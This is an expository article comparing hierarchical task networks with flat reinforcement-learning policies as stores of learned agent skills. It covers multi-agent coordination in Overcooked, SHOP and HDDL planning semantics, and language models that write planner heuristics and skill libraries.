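# Hierarchical task networks as a representation of learned agent skills, compared with flat policies for coordination

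## Agents, policies and the problem of acting together

A hierarchical task network (HTN) describes how an agent performs a task. Its rules break a large task, such as making a soup, into smaller ones, and keep dividing those until the agent can execute each step directly. For decades people wrote such rules by hand. Since 2025 researchers have also used large language models to write and repair them from records of what an agent did, so that the rules become a store of learned skills. The main alternative is to train a neural network by trial and error, so that its weights encode the behaviour. Comparing the two requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, especially when several agents have to work together.

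### States, actions, rewards and policies

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a character in a game. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule or trained network that maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is called a Markov decision process.

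The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 20 that arrives after a further 100 steps counts for about 7.3 now.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy from experience instead of instructions. The agent acts, observes the reward, and adjusts its policy. Some methods estimate the value of each action in each state and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods instead change the weights of a policy network directly, so that actions with better returns become more likely. Many of the cooking agents described below were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method. With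 either approach, the agent has to try enough actions to find good behaviour, then work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward.

### What "flat" and "hierarchical" mean

A flat policy is a single policy, usually a neural network trained end to end, that chooses every action without an explicit layer of tasks or skills. "End to end" means that the reward signal trains the whole network and nobody specifies the stages in between. A cook with a flat policy goes directly from observing the kitchen to an action such as "move left". It may behave exactly as if it had a plan to fetch an onion, but no part of the network is labelled as that plan. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a single network can still encode skills in its weights without representing them explicitly.

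Every Markov decision process has an optimal flat policy, one that uses only basic actions, whereas a fixed set of skills can exclude the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves it a great deal of learning but fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. A hierarchy usually offers faster learning, but even that is uncertain, since discovering a good hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the problem with a flat policy. The extra effort is worthwhile mainly when the agent can reuse the skills on many tasks.

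The word "hierarchical" covers three quite different designs, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One design is feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager network sets subgoals and a worker network earns its own reward for reaching them. The subgoal is typically a list of numbers, so a reader can learn little from the hierarchy. Each level also learns to meet its own local target, so the combined policy may fall short of the best flat policy, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

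Another design has a controller choose among trained skills. The standard formal version is the option, which consists of a policy, a condition on where it may start, and a function giving the probability that it stops in each state. An option for grasping might start when an object is near the robot's hand and stop when the hand holds it. The controller picks an option, lets it run, and picks again, so a task with hundreds of basic actions can require only a handful of decisions. If the controller may also pick basic actions, it can still reproduce the best flat policy.

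The design considered here uses written task rules, in symbols or code, that state which subtasks accomplish a task and under what conditions. A program can follow such rules without a neural network. Some older hybrids fall between written rules and trained skills. In a "hierarchy of abstract machines", the designer writes a partial program with marked choice points, and the agent learns what to do at each one. In the MAXQ method, the designer provides a tree-like breakdown into subtasks, and the agent learns how valuable each one is.

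Macro-actions blur the line between hierarchical and flat agents. A macro-action is a named step made up of many basic moves, such as "fetch an onion". In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees that choose only among macro-actions, while a path-finding routine plans the individual steps. The trained part of that agent is a single layer, but it sits on top of skills that people wrote. Any comparison between a hierarchical agent and a flat one therefore depends on the level at which each acts.

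### Several agents, one reward

The usual formal model of cooperation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, each agent's possible actions and observations, the probabilities of state transitions and observations, a reward function, and either a time limit or a discount factor. It differs from the single-agent case in that the next state and the team's shared reward depend on what all the agents do at once, and each agent gets only its own observation, which may show a small part of the true state.

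An agent with a partial view usually has to remember. A cook who sees only the neighbouring squares needs to recall where the plates were. So a local policy $\pi_i$ maps agent $i$'s whole history $h_i$ of actions and observations to its next action, and the joint policy is the set of all the local ones:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The joint policy is decentralized because it is a product of the agents' individual policies. The agents choose separately, and none can base its choice on something that only a teammate has seen.

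The difficulty grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has six actions, two agents have 36 joint actions, three have 216, four have 1,296, and ten have about 60 million. In general, $n$ agents with $k$ actions each have $k^n$. A central controller would have to choose among all of these joint actions at every step. Letting each agent choose from its own six actions avoids this, but the search is then over combinations of complete policies. With two agents, six actions, two possible observations and three steps, each agent has seven possible observation histories (one at the start, two after one step, four after two). This gives 6⁷ = 279,936 deterministic policies per agent and about 78 billion pairs. Solving a finite Dec-POMDP with a time limit is NEXP-complete, which essentially means doubly exponential time in the worst case, while the single-agent, fully observed problem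 takes polynomial time. Practical methods use sampling and approximation.

Macro-actions ease the problem by reducing the number of decisions, but teammates no longer finish their steps together, so each must reason about how far along the others are. Full visibility helps even more, because when every agent observes the whole state, one can solve the problem as if a single agent chose the joint actions, then give each agent its part. The agents must still agree on which joint plan to follow, since several may be equally good.

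Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error to earn reward in a shared environment. In its most common form, the learning algorithm may use all the agents' information during training, but each agent then acts only on its own observations. In self-play, agents train with copies of themselves or a fixed team, and researchers evaluate them with those same partners. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner, human or AI, that the agent never met in training. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, treat good cross-play between runs of one method as necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination, because agents that work well together across those runs may still fail with other partners.

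### Overcooked-AI

Much of the evidence comes from a single game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They take onions from a dispenser, put three in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players the same 20 points. A cook has six actions: four moves, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the square the cook is facing. One soup takes at least nine interactions, plus walking and waiting. Games lasted 400 timesteps, and the score was the total reward.

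The shape of the kitchen makes it a test of cooperation. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes the rule that if both players try to enter the same square, neither moves. Two cooks who meet head-on in a corridor one square wide are therefore stuck until one backs off. The models that Carroll and colleagues trained to imitate human players sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck agent take a random action. Their Cramped Room layout provokes such collisions, while Coordination Ring requires the cooks to get round a loop without blocking each other.

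Cooks also have to coordinate hand-offs. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone, so one must pass things to the other. In Counter Circuit the cooks can carry onions the long way round, but passing them over the counter is the better plan. Paleja and colleagues built a kitchen where mixed-ingredient dishes score more. A pair of scripted cooks that shared ingredients there scored 408 points, and a pair that worked separately scored 306. The kitchen was designed to reward sharing, so the size of the gap is partly a result of that choice. In Coordination Ring, when a person put an ingredient on the counter for a trained partner to pick up, the partner froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored 0. When the person instead worked separately, as the partner did, the team scored 40. This is a case study of one agent, but the behaviour will be familiar to people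 who have played with such agents.

The original game has a weakness as a test because both cooks see everything. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents separately and found that in Counter Circuit they averaged 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play. When the researchers started training games from a wider range of situations, cross-play rose to 140, even though no two of the agents had trained together. Most of the original gap therefore came from unfamiliar positions, not from a failure to agree on a way of working. Their new version of the game, OvercookedV2, restricts each cook's view and hides information such as the current recipe, so the players need to read each other.

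Other researchers made a version of the game with burgers instead of soup, which *CoWork-X* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses to test a library of task rules. Two cooks prepare three kinds of burger for a queue of up to four orders with deadlines. They earn 20 points for a delivered order and 5 for an intermediate step such as chopping lettuce, and lose 10 for a late or wrong order. Each game lasts 500 timesteps. Scores from the burger and soup versions are not comparable.

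### Language models that play, and what they cost in time

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions. In the common setup Amato describes, hand-written code turns the state of the game into text, a prompt adds the rules and the current legal options, the model outputs a high-level action, and more hand-written code turns that action into moves. The model itself usually does not learn.

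Each such choice takes time because a language model produces its answer piece by piece, and a model that reasons first may write a long passage before answering. In the example from *The World Won't Wait* (2026), Mario keeps walking toward an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. Tests that pause the game while the model responds hide this problem completely.

Delay remains a problem even for better models. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark built on the fast-moving game *League of Legends*, GPT-6 Astra took 16.67 seconds per request at high reasoning effort and 7.47 seconds at low effort. At low effort it responded more often per game (43.9 times against 27.1), and its task success rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. The effort setting changes the quality of the reasoning as well as its speed, so the comparison does not isolate delay, though less reasoning would normally be expected to hurt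 performance. Delay seems to hurt teams most. In *ROAR* (2026), a set of multiplayer shooting tasks, every model scored lower on average under real-time limits, and the cooperative tasks were particularly sensitive to late decisions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, found the same trade-off between speed and quality of action in a real-time Overcooked kitchen. Small models answered quickly but rarely acted usefully. Some more capable models chose useful actions but answered so late that penalties for missed orders pushed their scores below zero. Models that reasoned at length before acting earned fewer points, both per macro-action and overall, than many smaller models that answered directly. Playing alone, all of these models scored below a finite-state machine, a short hand-written program that switches between a few fixed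 modes of behaviour. The models are now old, but the same trade-off appears in *League of Legends*.

One answer is to call a language model between episodes instead of during them. In Lin and colleagues' system, the model reads the log after each episode and revises a file of task rules, which an ordinary program follows in the next episode. Play takes 2.6 seconds per episode, against 71.0 seconds for a competing agent that calls a model as it plays. The system still needs computation between episodes to revise the rules.

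Speed alone is not a reason to prefer task rules, though, because trained networks also act without consulting a language model, as does the ordinary code that the coding agents of Chirra and colleagues write as their policies. The case for rules is that a person can read them, change one without retraining the rest, and check some of their properties before anyone relies on them. Training a network, however, can find behaviour that no rule author thought to write down, including details as small as the timing of a single step in a narrow corridor. What, then, do we gain and lose by storing an agent's behaviour as task rules instead of network weights, especially when the agent has to work with others?

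## What a hierarchical task network is

An HTN has two kinds of rules. Operators describe steps an agent can execute directly, such as chopping a lettuce, and methods break larger tasks, such as making a burger, into smaller ones. A program called a planner applies the methods until only executable steps remain, and the resulting sequence of steps is the plan.

The idea is about twenty years older than its formal definition. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) traces it to a 1975 planner called NOAH, short for Nets of Action Hierarchies. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) lists the systems that followed, including Nonlin a year later and SIPE and O-Plan in 1984. Each had its own notion of a hierarchy. In 1994 Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau published a formal account of what a task network means, along with a planner, UMCP, that they proved correct. In 1998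 Nau's *SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner)* described the planner that made the approach popular, which plans tasks in the order the agent will carry them out. Its successor, presented by Nau, Au and colleagues in *SHOP2* (2003), won one of two awards for distinguished performance at the 2002 International Planning Competition.

### The definitions

The definitions below follow Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2020), in *HDDL*, with a precondition added to each method. A state $s$ is the set of facts that hold at some moment, and any fact outside the set is false. An operator $a$ has a name, a precondition $\text{pre}(a)$, and effects, which split into the facts it makes true, $\text{eff}^+(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{eff}^-(a)$. If the precondition holds in $s$, the agent can execute the step, and the new state is

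$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \text{eff}^-(a)) \cup \text{eff}^+(a)$$

Each step removes from the state the facts it makes false and adds the facts it makes true. A primitive task is a task that one operator carries out.

A compound task is only a name, such as "make a beef burger", and changes nothing in the world by itself. This basic formalism cannot record what the task should achieve, so the task's meaning comes entirely from its methods.

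A task network is a triple $(I, \prec, \alpha)$, where $I$ is a set of identifiers, $\alpha$ assigns a task to each identifier, and $\prec$ is the order of the tasks. The identifiers allow the same task to occur twice, as when two burgers each need a slice of bread. The order is partial if some pairs of tasks can happen in either sequence, and total if it fixes the sequence of every pair.

A method is a triple $m = (c, \text{pre}(m), tn_m)$, where $c$ is a compound task, $\text{pre}(m)$ is the condition under which the method applies, and $tn_m$ is the task network that replaces $c$. When a method is applied, its subtasks replace $c$ in the current network and keep the same ordering relative to the other tasks. For example, if the cook has to wash her hands before making the burger, she has to wash them before every step of making it.

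A planning problem consists of the operators and methods, an initial state, an initial task network, and optionally a condition that must hold at the end. A solution is a task network that contains only primitive tasks and results from repeatedly decomposing the initial network, possibly with further ordering constraints that the planner adds. At least one order of its tasks that respects $\prec$ must be executable from the initial state and satisfy the final condition, if there is one.

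Reaching the right final state is therefore not enough. If the rules put the beef burger before the lettuce burger, a plan that serves the lettuce burger first is not a solution, even though both customers get their food.

The definition also requires only one workable order, which matters for teams. Suppose one cook has to fry the beef, another has to turn off the stove, and no rule orders the two steps. The pair counts as a solution because frying first works, but if each cook acts when ready, the second may well turn off the stove before the first has fried the beef. A stricter definition requires every permitted order to work. Höller, Behnke and colleagues mention it in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014) as the rule in a related approach called hybrid planning. A task network that two agents will execute without a shared clock needs something closer to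 this stricter definition.

Researchers have also disagreed about what the hierarchy is for. In *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019) recall that planning competitions around 2000 treated methods almost exclusively as advice that speeds up the search. In their view, methods can also define which behaviour is legal. In a delivery problem, for example, the methods alone can ensure that a truck always departs from where it last arrived, even though no fact records its location. The operators in such a model make no sense without the methods. So a person who checks only a library's operators may miss constraints that exist solely in its methods.

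### A kitchen written as task rules

Most hierarchical planners long had their own input languages, so trying another planner meant rewriting the problem. Höller and colleagues designed the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language (HDDL) as a common language. It extends PDDL, the standard language of non-hierarchical planning, with compound tasks and methods, and the International Planning Competition used it for its hierarchical track in 2020.

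Consider a kitchen with two orders, one for a beef burger and one for a lettuce burger. On the counter are two breads, one piece of raw beef and one lettuce. Six operators are enough:

| Operator | Needs | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| cook | raw beef | raw beef | cooked beef |
| chop | lettuce | lettuce | chopped lettuce |
| stack-beef | cooked beef, a bread | both | beef burger |
| stack-lettuce | chopped lettuce, a bread | both | lettuce burger |
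| stack-both | cooked beef, chopped lettuce, a bread | all three | beef burger |
| serve | a burger | that burger | that order served |

There are three compound tasks. "Fill orders" has one method: make the beef burger, then make the lettuce burger. "Make lettuce burger" also has one, which applies if there is a lettuce: chop, stack-lettuce, serve. "Make beef burger" has two. The garnished method applies if there is raw beef and a lettuce, and its subtasks are cook, chop, stack-both and serve. The plain method applies if there is raw beef. In HDDL it looks like this:

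```
(:method plain
  :parameters (?b - bread)
  :task (make-beef-burger)
  :precondition (raw-beef)
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (cook)
    (stack-beef ?b)
    (serve beef-burger)))
```

The question mark indicates a variable, so one rule covers any bread. HDDL requires the author to declare every compound task by name. SHOP's language does not, so, as Höller and colleagues point out, if the author forgets to write an operator, the planner treats the missing step as a compound task and reports no error.

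HDDL cannot specify how long a step takes, which is inconvenient when a soup needs 20 timesteps in the pot. *HDDL 2.1* (2023) proposes an extension for time. *HDDLGym* (2025) connects HDDL files to Gym, a common interface for reinforcement learning environments, so that researchers can study several agents working on one hierarchical problem. The files need some modification first.

### How SHOP finds a plan

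SHOP keeps a current state and a list of tasks still to do, and repeats the following procedure.

1. If the list is empty, return the plan.
2. Otherwise take the first task on the list.
3. If it is primitive, find an operator whose precondition holds in the current state. Add that step to the plan, update the state, and drop the task from the list.
4. If it is compound, find a method whose precondition holds in the current state, and put the method's subtasks at the front of the list in place of the task.
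5. If no operator or method fits, go back to the most recent point where there was another choice, restore the state from that point, and try the alternative.

SHOP plans tasks in the order they will be executed, so it has the exact state when it reaches each one. Its preconditions can therefore include arithmetic and calls to outside programs.

In the kitchen, SHOP starts with "fill orders" and replaces it with the two burger tasks. Both methods for the beef burger apply. Suppose the file lists the garnished one first. SHOP simulates cooking the beef, chopping the lettuce, stacking both on bread 1 and serving. The state is now one served order and bread 2. Next comes the lettuce burger, whose only method needs a lettuce, and there is none. SHOP goes back to its latest choice, which was the bread, and tries bread 2 with the same result. Only then does it return to the choice of method and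 take the plain one. This time every step goes through:

| Step | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | raw beef, lettuce, bread 1, bread 2 |
| cook | cooked beef, lettuce, bread 1, bread 2 |
| stack-beef on bread 1 | beef burger, lettuce, bread 2 |
| serve | beef order served, lettuce, bread 2 |
| chop | beef order served, chopped lettuce, bread 2 |
| stack-lettuce on bread 2 | beef order served, lettuce burger |
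| serve | both orders served |

SHOP simulated twelve steps to find a plan of six. The extra steps used only computation because SHOP had not yet executed anything. An agent that executes each step as soon as it chooses it cannot take lettuce back out of the wrong burger, so it depends much more on good preconditions and a sensible order of methods.

SHOP2 relaxes the fixed order. If "fill orders" doesn't set an order between the two burgers' steps, the two three-step chains can interleave in 20 ways, all executable here as long as each burger gets its own bread. A second cook can then work on the lettuce while the first cooks the beef.

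Nau and colleagues describe SHOP2 as sound and complete for a large class of problems, meaning that it returns only correct plans and finds one if the rules allow one. A correct plan here is one that follows the rules in the file, even if those rules contain mistakes. At the planning competition in 2000, the SHOP team had made mistakes in two sets of rules written by hand. These led SHOP to wrong answers, and the judges disqualified it from those two domains.

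### When the planner tests a precondition

With totally ordered tasks, SHOP checks a method's precondition immediately before planning that method's first step, so the precondition still holds when the step runs. If tasks can interleave, a step from an unrelated task may come between the check and the first step.

After SHOP2 applies a method, it must continue with one of that method's subtasks before working on any other task. In an example from Nau and colleagues, two packages each need a truck. The method for dispatching a truck requires an available truck, and its first step reserves that truck. If SHOP2 could check availability for both packages before reserving a truck for either, it might dispatch the same truck twice.

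HDDL takes the simpler approach of turning each method's precondition into an extra step that only checks the condition and is placed before the method's other subtasks. Other steps can come between the check and those subtasks. Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, gives the example of a robot that must ship an order and also do maintenance on its loading bay. The shipping method requires an open bay, but maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. Under HDDL's rule, a valid plan can have the robot check that the bay is open, close it, load and dispatch the order through the closed bay, and then reopen it.

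Oates also counts how often the two readings differ in a slightly larger version. Shipping now consists of a step *c* and a subtask, in no fixed order, and the subtask is step *a* followed by step *b*. Both the shipping method and the subtask's method require an open bay. With the two maintenance steps, there are five steps, which can occur in 30 orders. HDDL's reading accepts all 30, while SHOP2's accepts 19. SHOP2's reading rejects the ten orders in which *a* comes while the bay is closed, and one more in which *c* starts the shipment while the bay is closed. The same file can therefore permit different behaviour in two planners, and a reader must know the planner to tell which behaviour to expect.

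HDDL's designers chose their rule partly because they saw no easy way to translate SHOP2's reading into ordinary task networks. Oates found a translation that adds two facts, *free* and *lock*. Checking a method's precondition replaces *free* with *lock*, and the method's first step changes it back. Every unrelated step requires *free*, so none can occur in between. The translation must also fix in advance which subtask will supply the first step. Since a method with unordered subtasks can start with any of several, the translation makes a copy of the method for each candidate. The resulting file is at most quadratically larger than the original, and Oates proved the translation correct in the proof checker Lean.

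Even under SHOP2's reading, the condition is guaranteed to hold only at the first step. If maintenance closes the bay after loading but before dispatch, the plan is still legal. SHOP2 has a keyword that forbids other tasks from coming between two given subtasks. Putting the condition in the operator as well is more robust. If "dispatch" itself requires an open bay, no planner will schedule it while the bay is closed. Neither safeguard covers changes the planner did not foresee, such as a human teammate taking the lettuce after planning has finished.

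### What task networks can express

A library of methods closely resembles a grammar. In their 2014 paper on language classes, Höller and colleagues treat primitive tasks as words, compound tasks as categories such as "noun phrase", and methods as rules for rewriting a category. All the plans that solve a problem then form a language, and its place among the known classes of languages shows how much structure the rules can impose.

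Take a cook who must pick up some number $n$ of plates, one on top of the other, and then put down the same $n$ plates. Two methods for a compound task "carry" describe this for every $n$:

- carry → pick up a plate, carry, put that plate down
- carry → pick up a plate, put that plate down

For three plates, the planner uses the first method twice and the second once. This produces three pick-ups followed by three drop-offs, with the last plate picked up being put down first. Each method adds one pick-up and one matching drop-off, so the plan always has equal numbers of both.

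A memoryless policy, which chooses its action from the current observation alone, has trouble here if the cook cannot see how many plates are left in the stack. It receives the same observation after the first drop-off and after the last, so it does the same thing both times. Adding a fixed amount of memory does not solve the problem for large $n$. A controller with $k$ memory states will then be in the same state after two different numbers of pick-ups and behave identically from that point on, so it gets at least one of the two cases wrong. The agent with task rules avoids this problem because its list of unfinished tasks serves as its memory.

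This is an advantage in memory, and its practical size depends on the task. If the stack is visible, a memoryless policy can do the task. If $n$ never exceeds three, a network with a little memory is enough. The theorem concerns tasks of unlimited length, which are rare in small kitchens.

Höller and colleagues prove that if all methods order their subtasks totally, the possible sets of plans are exactly the context-free languages, the class generated by ordinary grammars with nested rules. Partial order also allows sets of plans outside this class. For example, if two cooks each carry plates as above and their steps interleave freely, no context-free grammar can generate the resulting set of plans. The proof uses a long plan in which the first cook makes all his pick-ups, then the second makes all hers, then the first puts everything down, then the second does. If the set were context-free,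 certain parts of some short stretch of this plan could be repeated and the plan would still be legal. But any short stretch includes at most two neighbouring kinds of step, and these never belong to the same cook, so the repetition leaves someone with more pick-ups than drop-offs, or the reverse.

Ordinary planning with operators alone is far less expressive. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*, show that it cannot require an action to happen exactly three times in a row. If an agent chops twice, the second chop removes and adds the same facts as the first, so it leaves the state unchanged. Any goal condition met after three chops is therefore also met after one. An author could work around this by inventing differently named chops and facts that count them, whereas a method can list "chop"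 three times.

### Neighbouring representations

Classical planning uses the same kind of operators and accepts any sequence of steps that reaches a goal state. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020), which uses the later planner SHOP3, describes an HTN planner as producing actions that perform a task, rather than a path to a goal. The drawback is that the author must supply enough methods. Without a method for the lettuce burger, SHOP fails even if the operators could make one. Hierarchical goal networks combine the two approaches by using methods that break goals into subgoals. In an ICAPS workshop paper (2025), Chan, Roberts and Nau built such a planner for uncertain worlds, which uses methods where they exist and ordinary search where they do not.

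*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) shows the same robot mission in several notations. The robot must find a ball, approach it unless it is already close, grasp it and place it. In the finite-state machine, an event such as "ball found" moves the robot to the next mode. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) compares such transitions to the "go to" statement that programmers gave up because it made programs hard to follow.

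Game programmers developed behaviour trees as an alternative. A signal, or tick, runs from the root of the tree many times a second, and each node it reaches reports success, failure or "still running". A sequence node works through its children until one fails, and a fallback node works through them until one succeeds. According to the survey, behaviour trees and state machines can produce the same overall behaviour. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) controlled a robot with each. The robot behaved the same, but the tree became easier to maintain than the state machine as the task grew.

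A fallback node resembles a task with two methods, but its failures happen during execution rather than planning. SHOP's simulation shows during planning that the garnished burger leaves no lettuce. A behaviour tree that tries the garnished burger first chops the real lettuce, and the lettuce burger then fails. However, the tree rechecks its conditions at every tick, so it responds at once when something changes, whereas a finished plan needs a separate mechanism to detect and repair the damage. Filippone and colleagues describe HTNs in robotics as tools mainly for planning before execution, with controlled repair during it.

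A decision tree tests features of the current observation and ends in an action. The preconditions of a task's methods work in a similar way, but a decision tree starts from the top each time and has no unfinished subtasks to return to. The decision trees that Paleja and colleagues trained for *Overcooked* worked without subtasks, partly because each macro-action already covered many moves.

Options, the trained skills of hierarchical reinforcement learning, come closest to methods in purpose. But when an option ends depends on the state, while a compound task ends when its last subtask is done, even if it did not have the intended result. A method also contains named subtasks rather than a policy. An agent can learn and use options without a model of what its actions do, whereas a planner like SHOP needs operators that predict effects accurately. Attitudes to dividing behaviour by hand also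 differ. *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* (2015), which adds learning to behaviour trees, treats it as a way to use expert knowledge, and notes that researchers on hierarchical reinforcement learning generally see it as a problem to solve.

### How a planner decides what to try first

The planner backtracked only once in the kitchen example. Larger problems can require it to backtrack millions of times, so much of the work on HTN planners concerns the order in which they try alternatives. In SHOP2, this order is mostly determined by the person who writes the rules. A "sort-by" clause can tell the planner to consider the nearest truck or the cheapest flight first, and an optional mode continues after the first plan to look for one with a lower total cost. Nau and colleagues cite experiments in which planners with good hand-written rules quickly solved problems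 orders of magnitude more complicated than fully automatic planners could typically manage.

The alternative is to use a heuristic, a function that estimates how much work remains from a given point, and explore the most promising points first. One HTN heuristic, TDG, finds the decomposition of each pending task that requires the least work and adds up these amounts. Another, LMCount, counts the facts and tasks that every solution must include but the plan has not yet reached. The winner of the competition's first hierarchical track, in 2020, used no such heuristic, but in 2023 planners built on the heuristics of a system called PANDA won every total-order track.

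In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had language models write heuristics as Python programs. For each of seven domains, the prompt contained the HDDL file, the smallest and largest problems, an example heuristic from another domain and instructions on the programming interface. Each model wrote a batch of candidates; Claude Opus 4.6 wrote twenty. The researchers ran each candidate on the smallest problem for up to a minute, discarded those that crashed or ran out of time, and used the results to choose among the rest. They tested the chosen heuristics on all 180 problems, with 30 minutes for each.

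In the same planner, TDG solved 132 problems and LMCount 130. The language models' heuristics solved 143 when the researchers fixed one model and one search algorithm per domain beforehand. That figure still includes some hindsight, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the chosen model's candidates solved it. When the researchers picked the best model and algorithm for each problem afterwards, the heuristics solved 155, about the same as the 153 solved by PANDA's best configuration. The gains were largest where how much work a task takes depends heavily on the current state. In Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain, the search typically examined about a fiftieth as many points with the best generated heuristic as with TDG. In Towers, at most one method applies in any state, so no heuristic could help much.

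Of 928 candidate programs, 563 passed a basic check of the interface and 482 solved at least one problem. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no working heuristic in five of the six domains on which the researchers tried them. Those models are now well behind the best, so newer ones would probably fail less often. The fixed task order in all seven domains is a more lasting limitation for teamwork. Partial order, which allows two agents to work at the same time, gives a heuristic much more to estimate, and Meneguzzi and colleagues leave it for future work.

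Having a language model write heuristics is less risky than having it write methods. The planner in this experiment never discards an option because of its heuristic estimate, so a bad heuristic slows the search but cannot make an illegal plan legal. Methods determine which plans count as legal, so an error in a method can allow a plan that should be illegal.

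## How a library of methods is learned

Writing methods by hand takes time, and experts still make mistakes, as the SHOP team did in 2000. In *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning*, Langley (2025) reviewed two decades of research on programs that learn methods from example solutions and concluded that these programs had not yet replaced people. Most of them predate large language models. A language model can suggest a breakdown for almost any task, but someone then has to find out when the breakdown works.

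### What makes a skill "learned"

A skill is learned if its content comes from records of behaviour, such as an agent's own attempts, an expert's demonstrations or another planner's solutions. A skill that a language model writes from a description alone is a borderline case, because the experience it draws on comes from the model's training text.

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists functions, written instructions, folders of files, workflow graphs and small trained additions to a network as forms of skill. The forms that matter for a comparison with HTNs are network weights, program code, written instructions and methods.

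Suppose a cook learns from lost games not to put the last lettuce in a beef burger while someone is waiting for a lettuce burger. In a neural network, this lesson is a small change to many weights that makes the wrong move less likely. In program code, it is an if-statement that checks the order queue. For a language model, it can be a sentence in a file that the model reads. In an HTN, it is one more precondition on the garnished method. A planner tests the precondition and a program runs the if-statement every time, but a language model may read the sentence and still use the lettuce.

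*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) turns skills into small programs with two functions each. `should_activate` looks at the agent's situation and the action it is about to take, and decides whether the skill applies. `intervene` replaces the action or adds a hint to the text the model is working from. For example, if the agent is about to give a final answer without having read any source, a program can send it back to read one. `should_activate` works much like a method's precondition, but a method lays out the steps in advance, while these programs correct a step the model has already proposed.

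The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. On questions that require web searches, it got 31.2% right with no skills, 20.5% with skills as text in its prompt and 51.0% with the programs. Programs beat text by much less in mathematics (35.9% against 32.8%) and coding (63.4% against 61.2%). Search agents often fail by answering too early, which a program can easily detect, so the search test favoured programs. A larger model would probably also follow written advice more reliably.

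Liu and colleagues also trained the model on the corrected actions, which moved some skills from code into weights. Two of the programs then never fired on the cases that used to trigger them, but another, which splits complex questions into parts, was still needed. Only 8–38% of the improvement came from cases where a program no longer had to fire. The rest came from broader changes, such as searching and reading more. A lesson in the weights is therefore mixed up with everything else that training changed, and nobody can remove it on its own.

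In *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents*, Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found that code skills are also easy to accumulate. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a Python function for each family of related tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. When a function succeeds, the system extracts reusable pieces, merges similar ones and reruns the original tasks to check that they still work. For example, separate functions for logging in to a phone and to a payment service can become one function for logging in to any app. On the harder test, which included unfamiliar apps, the system solved 97.8% of task families with reuse and 82.0% without. But only about 11% of the 638 newly learned functions used on that test served more than one family.

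The idea of reusable subtasks comes from HTN planning, but these functions have no stated preconditions or effects. Rerunning a function tests it only on the tasks in the rerun. A planner that has a method and its operators can also predict that a skill will fail in a new situation.

### Why written skills help, and why choosing among them is hard

Written instructions are the easiest form to produce, and good ones help. On *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of 86 tasks, human-curated skills raised pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, but pass rates fell on 16 tasks. Skills that the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average.

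In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied why written skills help. They had agents attempt command-line tasks, then turned the successful and failed runs into both a cleaned-up record of the steps and a short skill file that says what to do, check and avoid. Across 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill file, 55.9% with the record and 59.1% with neither. The record seems to slow agents down by including dead ends, since they ran out of time in 10.6% of cases with the record and 4.4% with the skill file.

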